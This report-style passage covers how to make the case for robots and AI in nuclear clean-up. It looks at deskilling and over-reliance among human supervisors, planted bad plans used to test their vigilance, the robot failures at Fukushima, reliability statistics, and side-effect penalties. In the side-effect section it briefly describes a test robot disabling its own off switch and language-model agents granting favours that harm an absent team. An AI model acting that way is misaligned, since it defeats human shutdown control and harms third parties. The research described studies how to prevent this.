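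In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using an AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the AI. Before it was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they had used it in some examinations for a few months, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. Patients weren't assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for.

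The study is worrying for waste sorting, which also depends on spotting unusual objects in a cluttered picture. CNSC, ONR and US NRC suggest keeping a minimum level of qualification for staff whose jobs AI assists. A one-time qualification wouldn't prevent the kind of decline seen in Poland. Regular manual shifts, and practice on a mock-up where the trainer sets up faults, would do more. These measures cost money and give up some of the robot's speed, so the licensee should include both effects when comparing the robot with remote operation.

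### The case for people

Human supervisors have performed rather badly in the research so far, but most of the experiments measured how often people failed when given a tedious job or a machine set up to mislead them. In the same research, people did well when monitoring was their only task. The workers who sort waste by eye, with gamma checks, had produced no misconsignments when ONR reported on the process in 2026.

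People also bring general knowledge that nobody thought to put in the training data. An operator who sees a padlock on a canister, or a faded handwritten warning, knows that somebody put it there for a reason. The operator can stop, ring a retired colleague and wait days for an answer. Engineers can program a robot to stop and request help when it is uncertain, but this works only if the software can detect its own uncertainty. Adelard notes that specifications for autonomous systems often omit rare cases in which any human reader would have understood the intent.

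The remaining argument for a human supervisor is that a trained person who has to sign for a decision has a reason to take care over it, and can refuse. This is valuable if the person has the time, information and authority to decide differently. If not, Adelard warns, they may become a "liability sink", someone whose main function is to take the blame. An operator who needs 1.5 seconds to react but is expected to prevent a collision one second away is in this position. Blaming them afterwards would not reduce the risk, and the licensee would still be legally responsible for safety on the site.

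### Designs that help

The most promising change is to have the supervisor approve a plan before anything moves, as with the virtual cut that the Springfields team later developed. Nothing moves without approval, so the supervisor can take a minute to study the plan, rotate the image and ask a colleague. Reaction time and delay no longer matter, and the supervisor can still prevent an irreversible mistake.

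A preview of the arm's planned path does little to prevent over-reliance. The radiologists accepted wrong suggestions even though nothing was moving while they decided. The preview can also be wrong, because it is built from the software's model of the cell. If a pipe is missing from the model, a path through it will look clear. The operator therefore needs the live camera view next to the plan, and an automatic monitor should stop the arm if it strays from the plan or touches something unexpected.

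Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's may reduce over-reliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar methods on 199 people. Participants accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes than when they saw its suggestion with an explanation, but they liked these designs least. For a laser cut, the operator could mark any no-go areas before seeing the plan. Doing this for all 960 items in a day of sorting would remove most of the robot's benefit, so the licensee might reserve it for large or unusual items and a random sample of the rest.

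Previews also let the licensee measure how well supervisors catch bad plans. The licensee can insert plans it knows are bad, such as a cut through a pipe, and automatically block any that a supervisor approves. Airports similarly add pictures of weapons to the X-ray images that their screeners see. By the rule used for weld inspection in the previous section, a team that rejects 29 out of 29 planted errors has shown, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least 90% of errors like those. The planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange when nobody knows what the real ones will look like. Planting errors also makes looking for bad plans seem worthwhile. If 1 plan in 1,000 is really bad and the licensee adds 20 planted ones to every 1,000, about 2% of the plans that the operator sees are bad.

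Adelard also suggests reversing the roles, so that a person makes each decision and the AI raises an alert when its answer differs. In waste sorting, a worker could view each object on camera, away from the radiation, and choose its container while the software checks the choice. The worker stays in practice and has to look at every object, and repetition does not make the software less reliable. This would save less labour than an autonomous robot, and a worker who gets many false alerts may learn to dismiss them. But it would give the licensee a growing record of cases where the worker's and software's choices differed, and a laboratory measurement of each disputed object would show which was right.

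## What the failure record shows

A robot's failure record lists what went wrong, why, what harm followed, and how many hours or tasks the robot completed over the same period. Without the hours or tasks, nobody can calculate a failure rate. Two failures would rule a robot out of most jobs if they happened within 20 hours, but a robot that failed twice in 20,000 hours might be very reliable.

The best-documented failures of nuclear robots are at Fukushima Daiichi, because TEPCO has published the dose rates, photographs and suspected causes from many of its attempts to look inside the damaged reactors. *Remote Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi* (Asama, 2024) lists about forty kinds of remotely controlled machine that have worked there, but not how long each one ran. The record is therefore a good source on why robots failed, but it gives little basis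 for estimating failure rates.

### Four robots that stayed behind

Quince, a tracked robot that could climb stairs, trailed a communications cable because radio signals didn't reach it inside the reactor buildings. On 20 October 2011, on its sixth mission, it climbed to the fifth floor of the Unit 2 building and measured radiation of up to 250 millisieverts per hour, according to TEPCO's *Result of Airborne Radiation and Temperature of 1st to 5th floor* (2011). On the way back, the cable snagged and failed, and Quince stopped on the third floor. Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2012 that it was still there. Its two successors had an automatic cable winder, and a fixed camera instead of one with moving parts.

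Quince was lost once in six missions. With so few missions, the true chance of losing it on each one could have been anywhere from under 1% to over 50%.

On 10 April 2015, TEPCO sent a robot into a containment vessel, the sealed structure around a reactor, for the first time. The 60-centimetre crawler went into Unit 1 through a narrow pipe and then folded into a U shape. It entered at 9:25 a.m., and its operators lost control just after 2 p.m., when it had examined 14 of 18 planned points (IBTimes UK). TEPCO's *Development of a technology to investigate inside the Reactor Primary Containment Vessel* (2015) explains that a fallen object blocked the planned route, so the operators took another, where the right-hand track caught in a gap between two plates of the floor grating. TEPCO cut the cable on 13 April. The loss was less serious than it sounds, because the designers had expected the radiation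 to limit the robot to a single use.

A replacement crawler surveyed the other side of the vessel, then went to look at the stuck one. It still worked on 20 April, when TEPCO decided to abandon it. To get it out, the operators had to straighten it and draw it back through the pipe, and they relied on a separate camera to check its shape. That camera had deteriorated, apparently because of radiation. TEPCO judged that the robot might catch in a flexible section of the pipe, and parked it by a wall where it wouldn't obstruct later work. In effect, TEPCO gave up a working robot to protect its way into the vessel. (The next section deals with lasting loss of access.)

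On 9 February 2017, TEPCO used a cleaning robot in Unit 2 to try to clear a rail that led towards the space under the reactor. The robot cleared about 1 metre of the planned 5 before its camera malfunctioned and the operators pulled it out. A week later, TEPCO sent a 5-kilogram scorpion-shaped robot along the same rail, over the remaining deposits. Its left track stopped moving about 3 metres short of its destination, according to World Nuclear News' *Robot surveys Fukushima Daiichi containment vessel* (2017). TEPCO cut the robot's cable and left it beside the rail.

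TEPCO's *Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel Investigation at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2017) gives two estimates of the radiation where the scorpion robot stopped. The robot's dosimeter implied about 210 sieverts per hour, while the specks radiation made on the camera image implied 5 to 13. The higher estimate is at least 16 times the lower one, so it's hard to say how much radiation the robot had absorbed when it failed.

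Three of the four crawlers that entered a containment vessel up to that point never came out. Quoting this as a 75% loss rate would be misleading because the count stops just after a loss. Including later entries, such as the Unit 1 crawler described in *Result of Investigation for Inside PCV in 1F-1 by Shape Changing Robot*, could change the figure a good deal. Press counts are no more dependable. In 2015, IBTimes UK wrote that TEPCO had retrieved all 15 robots it had sent in earlier, although Quince had been stranded for more than three years.

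### Five pipes and two cameras

By 2024, TEPCO was ready to take a sample of melted fuel from Unit 2, using a telescopic device that could reach about 22 metres and had a gripper on the end. Workers would push the device into the vessel with five numbered pipes, each 1.5 metres long, and operators in a separate room would then control it. On 22 August, workers about to connect the first pipe noticed that it was the wrong one, because the pipes were in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, 5.

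TEPCO's *Causes and Countermeasures for Suspension of Unit 2 PCV Fuel Debris Trial* (2024) traces the mistake back to late July:

1. Contractors carried four of the pipes to the passage beside the reactor. They left pipe 1 behind because they were close to their planned dose for the day, but reported that they had moved all five.
2. Their manager accepted the report without going to look, because of the radiation.
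3. The next day, workers threaded a cable through the four pipes. The manager noticed that one was missing, found it and assumed it was pipe 2, without reading the number.
4. Pipes 2, 3 and 4 are identical, so the manager decided that their order didn't matter and had the missing pipe put in fourth place. It was in fact pipe 1, which has different fittings but looks the same from outside.
5. TEPCO confirmed that the cable was in the pipes, but didn't check their order.

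The workers' full-face masks made the numbers hard to read, and the operators in the control room couldn't see the numbers at all. Training hadn't covered carrying the pipes, because TEPCO regarded that as ordinary preparation.

Several people could have caught the mistake, but their checks weren't independent. The contractors and their manager both cut their checks short because of the radiation, and the manager and TEPCO both assumed that earlier steps had gone to plan. The mistake lasted more than three weeks, until someone compared the pipe with the plan.

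Nobody was hurt, and the device had not yet passed the valve into the vessel. But the workers couldn't correct the order of the pipes within their permitted exposure time, so the job stopped. A TEPCO spokesman called it "a basic mistake", according to Nuclear Engineering International. TEPCO marked the pipes, began checking such work itself, and restarted the job on 10 September.

A week later, two of the device's four cameras stopped sending usable pictures. TEPCO's *Replacing the Cameras for the Unit 2 Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024) suggests that high radiation was a probable cause. Engineers left the cameras somewhere less radioactive, hoping that built-up electric charge would drain away, but neither this nor a higher voltage fixed them. Workers had to replace both cameras by hand. For the one fixed to the arm, they planned to reach through a hatch in the enclosure wearing cotton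 gloves and three layers of rubber gloves.

The retrieval restarted on 28 October, and the first sample left the vessel in early November. TEPCO had expected the whole job to take two weeks, but it took about eleven. A second attempt in April 2025 produced 0.187 grams, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO releases initial analysis of Fukushima-2 fuel debris sample* (2025). The total so far is about 0.9 grams, so the first sample must have weighed about 0.7 grams.

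### Late 2026

The arm that entered Unit 2 on 2 October 2026 is 18 metres long and weighs 4.6 tonnes. TEPCO hopes to use what it learns to collect several more grams in 2027 (Jiji Press). The investigation was moved to the 2026 financial year because engineers had changed the arm's onboard camera and needed to do more checks, according to JAEA, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. TEPCO had also lost a crawler because of a camera eleven years earlier.

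More routine remote work seems to be going better. By mid-August, a remotely controlled crane had removed 28 unused fuel assemblies and 7 of the 587 spent ones from the Unit 2 pool, according to Japan Times' *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor* (2026). TEPCO planned to pause from October, partly to make space in the pool that receives the fuel. Even if all 35 lifts went perfectly, the 3/n bound would rule out only failure rates above about 9%.

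AI robots are still at the planning stage. Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, relays a report in the newspaper Nikkei that the Japanese government and TEPCO want to use "physical AI", which controls robots autonomously. The candidates include drones to survey the buildings, robots to gather data, and arms to cut up and remove pipes. The industry ministry plans to budget about 400 billion yen. Much of the money would go toward preparing for large-scale debris retrieval from Unit 3, which TEPCO expects to do in the 2037 financial year.

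### Chernobyl's roof

The Chernobyl explosion in 1986 threw fuel and graphite from the reactor onto neighbouring roofs. Soviet authorities tried to clear the roofs with remote-controlled machines. A West German one called Joker failed soon after it reached the roof, and most accounts blame radiation damage to its electronics. A Soviet robot called STR-1, which used technology from the Lunokhod Moon rovers, lasted longer. But the authorities eventually sent in more than 3,000 men, who shovelled debris for a few minutes or less at a time.

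Chernobyl shows what happens when robots fail during urgent work, but these accounts come largely from people who took part and from later histories. They don't include operating hours, so they add examples to the record but no failure rates.

### Sorting the failures by cause

The seven Fukushima cases can be classified as follows:

| Event | Main cause | Did the equipment come back? |
|---|---|---|
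| Quince, October 2011 | Communication: the cable snagged | No |
| Unit 1 crawler, 10 April 2015 | Mechanical: a track caught in the floor | No |
| Replacement crawler, 20 April 2015 | Radiation damage to a separate camera | No, TEPCO chose to leave it |
| Cleaning robot, 9 February 2017 | Probably radiation damage to its camera | Yes |
| Scorpion, 16 February 2017 | Mechanical: a track stopped | No |
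| Sampling device, August 2024 | Human error in preparation | Yes |
| Sampling device, September 2024 | Probably radiation damage to two cameras | Yes |

Joker's failure at Chernobyl counts as radiation damage, and TEPCO's list is certainly incomplete. Asama's similar summary of the causes lists communication failures, misoperation and radiation as direct factors, and unproven prototypes and unknown surroundings as underlying ones. *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* found that the major lessons were about organisation and how people ran the operations. None of the seven failures came from a faulty software decision.

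Radiation is the easiest cause of failure for engineers to test for. Asama describes a test in which four commercial cameras of the same model failed after absorbing between 141 and 224 gray. (The gray measures absorbed energy, and for gamma rays one gray is roughly one sievert.) At 10 sieverts per hour, about the highest level the crawlers met in Unit 1, the weakest camera would last about 14 hours and the strongest about 22. A licensee that tests only one camera should therefore leave a wide margin when relying on others of the same model. Asama's team also planned for camera failures, using software that combined the four views into one picture from above and could still produce that picture after the first cameras had failed.

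### How often field robots fail

Engineers usually express reliability as the mean time between failures, the total operating time divided by the number of failures. The classic studies of robots outside the laboratory are more than twenty years old and useful mainly as history. Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability Analysis of Mobile Robots*, followed 13 robots over two years and found a mean of about 8 hours between failures. The robots were available for use less than half the time.

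*How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (2005) combined ten studies of 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle (UGV). The mean time between failures ranged from 6 to 20 hours. In one military trial from 1997, robots failed 35 times in 32 days. The main cause of failure varied between studies. The control system caused 54% of failures in one study, while the parts that move the robot or handle objects caused 50% in another.

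If failures occur at a steady rate, the chance of finishing a mission of t hours without one is e^(−t/m), where m is the mean time between failures. For a four-hour mission, that gives:

- 51% if the mean is 6 hours
- 61% if it is 8 hours
- 82% if it is 20 hours

By that standard, losing a prototype after four and a half hours in Unit 1 was not surprising. But these studies counted any fault that stopped the robot or its equipment from working normally, including many that someone could fix on the spot. Nobody can reach a robot inside a containment vessel to replace a loose track, so a failure there is much more likely to mean losing the robot, even if failures are no more frequent.

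Newer robots do better, at least in easier places. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge, Jovan and colleagues, 2017) describes mobile robots that worked in security and care settings for a total of 104 days across four deployments. The robots chose their own routes and covered 116 kilometres. This is better evidence about autonomy than anything from Fukushima, but the robots drove on flat indoor floors, with no radiation and with people nearby who could rescue them. No study of similar size seems to exist for robots on nuclear sites.

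### What the record can support

People chose the movements in all seven Fukushima cases, so the software had almost no opportunity to make a faulty decision. The count of zero faulty decisions is therefore not evidence of how often an autonomous robot would make one. The 3/n bound can't be used to limit that rate, because n is zero.

The robots at Fukushima have been controlled remotely, so neither supporters nor sceptics of autonomy can rely much on their record. Supporters might point out that robots have worked there for fifteen years without software causing a serious failure. Sceptics might reply that robots keep getting stuck there, so it would be reckless to let them make decisions.

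The loss of Quince is a better argument for autonomy. Quince ran on a battery, so when its cable failed it lost contact with its operators but still had power. If it had been able to drive itself back after losing contact, it might have got out. This is a good reason to consider automatic return, a much more limited function than choosing what to inspect. But automatic return might not have saved Quince, because the robot was still on the third floor, TEPCO's map marks piping and building materials in its way, and a snagged cable can hold a robot back as well as cut off its communications.

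Autonomy would have made less difference to the other failures. Better route planning might have kept the 2015 crawler away from the gap in the floor, if its sensors could detect the gap. Software can't free a jammed track or repair a camera. People would still have to carry an autonomous robot in and assemble it, under the same pressure as the workers who mixed up the pipes.

The categories would be harder to apply to an autonomous robot. The 2015 crawler's failure counts as mechanical because its track caught, but this happened on a detour that the operators had chosen. If software had chosen the same detour, investigators might well have blamed a faulty decision. Comparing autonomous and remotely operated robots fairly would require the same rule for both, and a log of what the robot's sensors showed when the operator or software chose the route.

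The record supports narrower claims. A licensee with an autonomous robot can cite Fukushima as evidence that cables snag, that cameras fail at doses engineers can measure beforehand, and that preparation needs its own checks. The licensee can also use the record to design tests, such as covering two of the robot's four cameras to see whether the software stops the work. In September 2024, people noticed the missing pictures and halted the work, which an autonomous robot would have to do for itself.

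### The people who would otherwise do the work

A robot's failures matter mainly in comparison with the alternative. There was no safe alternative to a robot inside the Unit 1 containment vessel, where the crawler measured 7 to 9.7 sieverts per hour along its route. A person there would probably receive a fatal dose within an hour, so losing two crawlers to get those measurements was clearly better than sending anyone in.

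At the hottest point on the fifth floor of the Unit 2 building, where the dose rate was 250 millisieverts per hour, a person would reach the British annual limit of 20 millisieverts in less than five minutes. Using a robot also exposes people to some radiation. TEPCO's *Investigation on the operating floor of the Reactor Building of Unit 2* (2012) sets out the plan for sending one of Quince's successors to the same floor. TEPCO expected each person who entered the building to cut cables to receive 4.5 millisieverts. A person standing at the hottest point would receive that much in 65 seconds, too little time to survey the floor, so the robot was still much the better choice. But the licensee should count the support team's dose when it claims that a robot spares people radiation.

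Glovebox work is a closer comparison because people do it every day. In February 2017, a worker at Sellafield suffered a puncture wound in a glovebox, and radioactive material entered the wound. ONR prosecuted Sellafield Ltd, which pleaded guilty and was fined £380,000 in 2019. This injury couldn't have happened if a robot arm had been in the port instead of a gloved hand.

The wound, though, is weak evidence about risk for the same reason as the lost robots. It is one event, with no published figure for the hours people spent working in gloveboxes. Companies publish injury rates and doses for their whole workforce, but neither Sellafield Ltd nor ONR seems to publish a rate of contaminated wounds per hour of glovebox work. If the rate were one per 200,000 hours, an arm would have to run for 600,000 hours without an equally serious accident to show, by the 3/n bound, that it was safer. A licensee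 can't wait that long, so it has to argue from how each accident happens. Workers whose hands are outside the glovebox can't be wounded this way, but a torn sleeve, a dropped container or a repair could still hurt someone.

Repairs are where the robot's reliability affects people's safety. Suppose an arm takes over 1,000 hours of glovebox work, and each time it fails, someone has to put their hands in the gloves for an hour to free it. Suppose also that an hour of this is ten times as dangerous as an hour of ordinary glovebox work, because there may be damaged equipment inside. (These figures are invented.)

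| Mean time between failures | Hours of repair by hand | Equivalent hours of ordinary glovebox work |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 125 | 1,250 |
| 10 hours | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 hours | 10 | 100 |

An arm as unreliable as the robots in the 2003 study would cause more wounds than it prevented, while one that ran for 100 hours between failures would prevent nine in ten. A good industrial arm should be much more reliable than those old mobile robots, but its manufacturer tested it without the sleeve, the gripper or the radiation. The licensee can also reduce the danger of each repair, for example by making the arm easy to withdraw through its port.

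### Who collects the failures

Several systems already collect reports of nuclear incidents. The standard British site licence requires the licensee to notify, record, investigate and report incidents, and ONR publishes information on the more serious ones. The US Department of Energy runs the Occurrence Reporting and Processing System. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Energy Agency run FINAS, through which countries share lessons from incidents at fuel-cycle plants.

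Event-reporting systems select events mainly for their importance to safety. A robot that gets stuck and harms nobody may therefore never appear in them, though the same fault could be serious on another site. TEPCO said that the pipe mix-up raised no nuclear safety issue, and outsiders know the details because the company chose to publish them. Most licensees are under less public scrutiny than TEPCO, and few have published failures in such detail.

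No shared reporting system specifically for nuclear robots seems to exist. To calculate and compare failure rates, sites would need at least the following from each other:

- the hours each robot worked or the tasks it attempted, including those where nothing went wrong
- whether a person or the software chose the action that led to the failure
- the version of the software
- every time a guard or a supervisor had to step in, even if no harm followed
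- how people recovered the robot, and what dose they received

Other industries collect some of this data. Offshore oil companies have pooled records of equipment failures and running times since the 1980s in a database called OREDA, so an engineer can look up the failure rate for a type of pump or valve. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how far the cars drove and how often a person took over. Companies differed in what they counted as a takeover, which made their figures hard to compare, so nuclear sites would have to agree on definitions first. NASA runs a confidential system where pilots and others in American aviation can report their own mistakes. Reporting is voluntary, so the reports can't show how often mistakes happen, but people are more willing to explain what happened.

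Nuclear sites would probably need both kinds of report. A log that the robot keeps automatically would supply the hours, the software version and the interventions. It probably wouldn't show that a worker had left a pipe behind because of the dose, or that a manager hadn't gone to look. Suppliers may object to sharing software details, and licensees may worry that reporting a harmless failure will attract an inspector. In Britain, the NDA, which pays for the clean-up, could make a shared log a condition of its robot contracts. Hours from different sites could be treated as one body of evidence only if the robots ran the same software on similar work. For robots that people steer, even a log of hours, cable faults and camera failures would improve on what is available now.

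## Side effects that cannot be undone

A failure rate counts a stuck robot and a punctured waste tank as one failure each, although people can do far more about one than about the other. Mistakes and side effects (changes that a robot causes and its task did not call for) fall into three groups:

- Reversible: people can restore the earlier state. A robot puts a box on the wrong shelf, and someone moves it back.
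- Recoverable: nobody can restore the earlier state, but people can reach a safe one at a cost. A robot splits a waste drum, and workers seal it inside a larger one.
- Irreversible: some of the harm remains whatever anyone does. A worker breathes in plutonium.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly reversing a software agent's changes to things like files and databases. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change in the meantime. Old nuclear sites often lack this record, so even a careful operator may not know what to restore.

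"Recoverable" needs a limit, because people could recover almost anything with enough time and money. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) measures reversibility against time and cost limits set beforehand in a contract. A licensee could set similar limits in a safety case, for example by requiring that workers can retrieve the robot within a month and with a dose of less than 1 millisievert.

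Four mistakes show how the groups apply:

| Mistake | Can people restore the earlier state? | Can they reach a safe state? |
|---|---|---|
| A robot gets stuck in a duct | Yes, if they can pull it out | Often, by leaving it there, unless it blocks the only way in |
| An arm cuts the wrong pipe | No, but a weld may work as well | Yes, if the pipe was empty. Leaked liquid may be out of reach |
| Plutonium dust spreads through a room | No, because cleaning never removes all of it | Yes for the room, by cleaning it and sealing in the rest. No for anyone who breathed the dust |
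| Waste goes into the wrong container and is sealed in cement | No | Yes, if the records show which block to break open |

The robot arm makes the same movement whether the pipe is full or empty, so a licensee can't judge whether a cut will have irreversible side effects without knowing what is in the pipe. Mistakes can also become harder to undo over time. An item in the wrong tray is easy to move until someone pours in the cement. After that, someone has to find the right block and break it open, which raises dust. Once the block is in a disposal site, they may also have to move a lot of other waste to reach it.

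### The drum that burst underground

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico is a repository for American defence waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements, more than 600 metres down in a salt formation. On 14 February 2014, a drum burst there. Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed it with nitrate salts and an organic cat litter meant to soak up liquid. This was a mistake because nitrates can make organic material burn.

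An assessment team set up by the Department of Energy (2015) traced the release to this one drum and found that its contents were chemically incompatible. According to GAO's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Recovery Demonstrates Cost and Schedule Requirements Needed* (2016), the reaction heated the drum until the pressure forced off the lid and threw waste onto surrounding drums. The release contaminated 21 people at a low level, and a small amount of radioactivity escaped above ground.

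The repository stayed closed for nearly three years, according to The Hill. It reopened in 2017 on a limited scale because air from the contaminated area had to pass through filters, which had cut the airflow from 425,000 cubic feet a minute to 60,000. As late as 2022, staff could do only one job at a time: mine, maintain the tunnels or dispose of waste. A new ventilation system that roughly tripled the airflow came into use in 2025, eleven years after the accident.

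The department expected to spend $242 million on restarting limited operations, but GAO found that the work went about $64 million over that. The ventilation system cost another $485 million, according to ExchangeMonitor's *New WIPP ventilation system, utility shaft ended up costing about $770M* (2026). Together these come to about $790 million, excluding a new shaft that cost $282 million but also serves the repository's expansion. Some of the recovery money went on damage from an unrelated truck fire nine days before the drum burst. The campaign group WISE International, in *WIPP waste fiasco could cost US$2 billion*, says the total could exceed $2 billion with indirect costs, and mentions a $74 million settlement with New Mexico over the two accidents.

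WIPP is working again, so the accident was mostly recoverable, but it caused a lasting loss of disposal space. The department had planned to fill the hallways between the disposal areas with waste and had counted them as two of the repository's ten panels. GAO's *Construction Challenges Highlight the Need for DOE to Address Root Causes* (2022) reports that the accidents led the department to give up this plan, partly because it couldn't maintain the hallways properly during the closure.

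WISE International's *One deep underground dump, one dud* counts 368 underground drums of waste comparable to that in the burst drum, 55 of them in the same room. The operators tried to isolate them with steel bulkheads and barriers of mined salt, which reduces the danger but doesn't undo the packing mistake.

A robot that packs waste could produce a batch like this faster than people can. The number of bad drums is roughly the packing rate multiplied by the time before anyone notices the mistake. At ten drums a day, a mistake that goes unnoticed for 60 days produces 600 bad drums. A check that finds it after one day would limit the number to ten without slowing the robot.

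### Penalising change

AI researchers have looked for a way to make a robot avoid damage that nobody told it to avoid. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster. Its designers could penalise it for breaking the vase, but they couldn't list every object in the building that it might damage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a similar problem with a real robot, a vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal mess and spread it around the house. A decontamination robot could spread radioactive dust on its wheels in the same way.

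One of the remedies Amodei and colleagues discuss is to penalise change in general. They assume that the surroundings are already fairly good by human standards, so that a random change is more likely to make them worse than better. The robot then maximises

r − β × d

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world is from a "baseline", and β sets how much the difference counts. The baseline is the state of the world with which the robot compares its results. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three baselines:

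- The starting state is the world as it was when the robot began. A robot with this baseline may try to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. In one test, it took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.
- Inaction is the world as it would be by now if the robot had never acted. This baseline can lead a robot to undo its own work. In another test, the robot earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke, then put the vase back because the vase would have broken without the robot.
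- Stepwise inaction is the world as it would be if the robot had skipped only its latest action. This avoids both problems, as long as the robot also predicts the delayed effects of each action.

### Relative reachability

The robot also needs a way to measure d. It could ask only whether it can get back to the baseline, but then breaking one vase counts as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many possible states of the world the robot has put out of reach:

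d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0)

Here N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state s. The baseline is b and the present state is x. R(x, s) measures how easily the robot can get from x to s, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). In some versions, R also falls a little with each extra step needed to reach s. The "max" means that the robot is penalised for options it has lost but not rewarded for new ones.

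For example, suppose a drum blocks a robot's way. The drum can stand in two places on a raised platform or two on the floor below, one of which is a corner. The robot can push the drum off the platform but can't lift it back, and it can't get the drum out of the corner. At the start, the robot can still move the drum to any of the four positions.

- If the robot pushes the drum to the open floor, it loses two positions of the four, so d = 0.5.
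- If it pushes the drum into the corner, it loses three, so d = 0.75.

The robot earns 10 for the quick route, which leaves the drum in the corner, and 9 for the slower route, which leaves it on the open floor. With β = 10, the quick route scores 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 and the slower one scores 9 − 5 = 4, so the robot takes the slower route. If the penalty had depended only on whether the robot could put the drum back on the platform, both routes would have lost the full 10, and the robot would have taken the quick one.

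The experiments gave the same result. In a box-pushing test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), robots with the simple measure pushed the box into a corner whichever baseline they used, while those with relative reachability took the safer, longer route. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability also did well in the sushi and vase tests. All the tests took place in tiny simulated grids. Calculating relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, so a world with 10,000 states needs 100 million comparisons. Krakovna and colleagues say this is impractical for anything more complex than these grids.

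### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the loss of useful abilities instead of the loss of states. The designer gives the robot some extra goals, called auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue. It only keeps track of how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total score that the robot could still earn on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The robot then maximises

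R(s, a) − λ × penalty ÷ scale

where R is the reward for its real task and λ sets how cautious it is. The scale is usually the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which keeps the result from depending on the units of the scores.

In a small example, a bottle stands in the way of a robot arm in a glovebox. The robot can sweep it aside, which breaks it, or lift it out of the way. It has three auxiliary goals:

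| Auxiliary goal | Score if it does nothing | If it sweeps the bottle | If it lifts the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle on the left | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Bottle on the right | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Clear tray | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Penalty ÷ scale | 0 | 17 ÷ 20 = 0.85 | 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1 |

Sweeping earns 1 for the real task, and lifting earns 0.9 because it takes longer. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, sweeping scores about 0.43 and lifting about 0.83, so the robot lifts the bottle.

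The penalty counts gains as well as losses in what the robot can achieve later. A robot that disables its own off switch gains a lot of this ability, and Turner and colleagues wanted to discourage that. They ran five small tests, including the off switch, a crate that could get stuck in a corner, and a person in the robot's way. The full method passed all five, while a robot with no penalty failed three. A version that learned from experience, without a model to predict later events, failed the off-switch test. The version of relative reachability they tested failed two, but they expected it to pass if it used the same baseline and treatment of gains as the full method.

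Their most surprising result was that as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects. This is probably because a broken or stuck object interferes with many different goals, including ones nobody chose. The result is encouraging for a designer who can't list everything that matters, although a grid with a single crate is much simpler than a cell full of pipes.

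### What has followed

Later research has mostly changed what the robot tries to preserve or how it learns what is permanent. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards a robot for staying able to do tasks it might be given later. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a 2021 method that uses the order of observations to learn which actions are reversible. If intact bottles appear only before broken glass in the recordings, breaking a bottle is probably permanent.

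*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, which could be people or smaller AI models. The method raises λ after each bad outcome and lowers it after good ones. This keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes close to a chosen target, provided the robot always has a safe action to fall back on. The drawback for irreversible harm is that the method learns partly from the accidents it is meant to prevent.

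Such penalties have a drawback outside grids too. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested language-model agents that did favours for one another, some of which could harm an absent team. A penalty for that harm cut the share of these risky favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted favours less often, at a rate of 70.5% instead of 77.5%, so they were safer partly because they helped less.

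None of these methods seems to have a published test on a nuclear robot.

### When the job is to change things permanently

All of these measures are awkward to apply to clean-up. They are based on the assumption that the world is fairly good as it is, but a licensee sends in a robot because the building is dangerous and getting worse. The robot's job is also to make permanent changes, such as cutting up a tank.

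Relative reachability shows the problem clearly. An old tank holds sludge, which can be in one of four states: in the tank, in a skip, set in cement or in the ground. From the tank, the robot can bring about any of them. Once the sludge is in cement or in the ground, it stays there. If nobody acts, the tank will leak within ten years. After those ten years, the penalties are:

| What happened | d, compared with the starting state | d, compared with inaction |
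|---|---|---|
| The robot set the sludge in cement | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The robot punctured the tank | 0.75 | 0 |
| The robot did nothing and the tank leaked | 0.75 | 0 |

With the starting state as the baseline, success and disaster receive the same penalty, because each leaves one of the four states within reach. With inaction as the baseline, only success is penalised, because it removes the option of sludge in the ground, which nobody wanted. Puncturing the tank carries no penalty because the tank would have leaked anyway. The stepwise baseline gives penalties in between, but it still penalises the cement more than the puncture.

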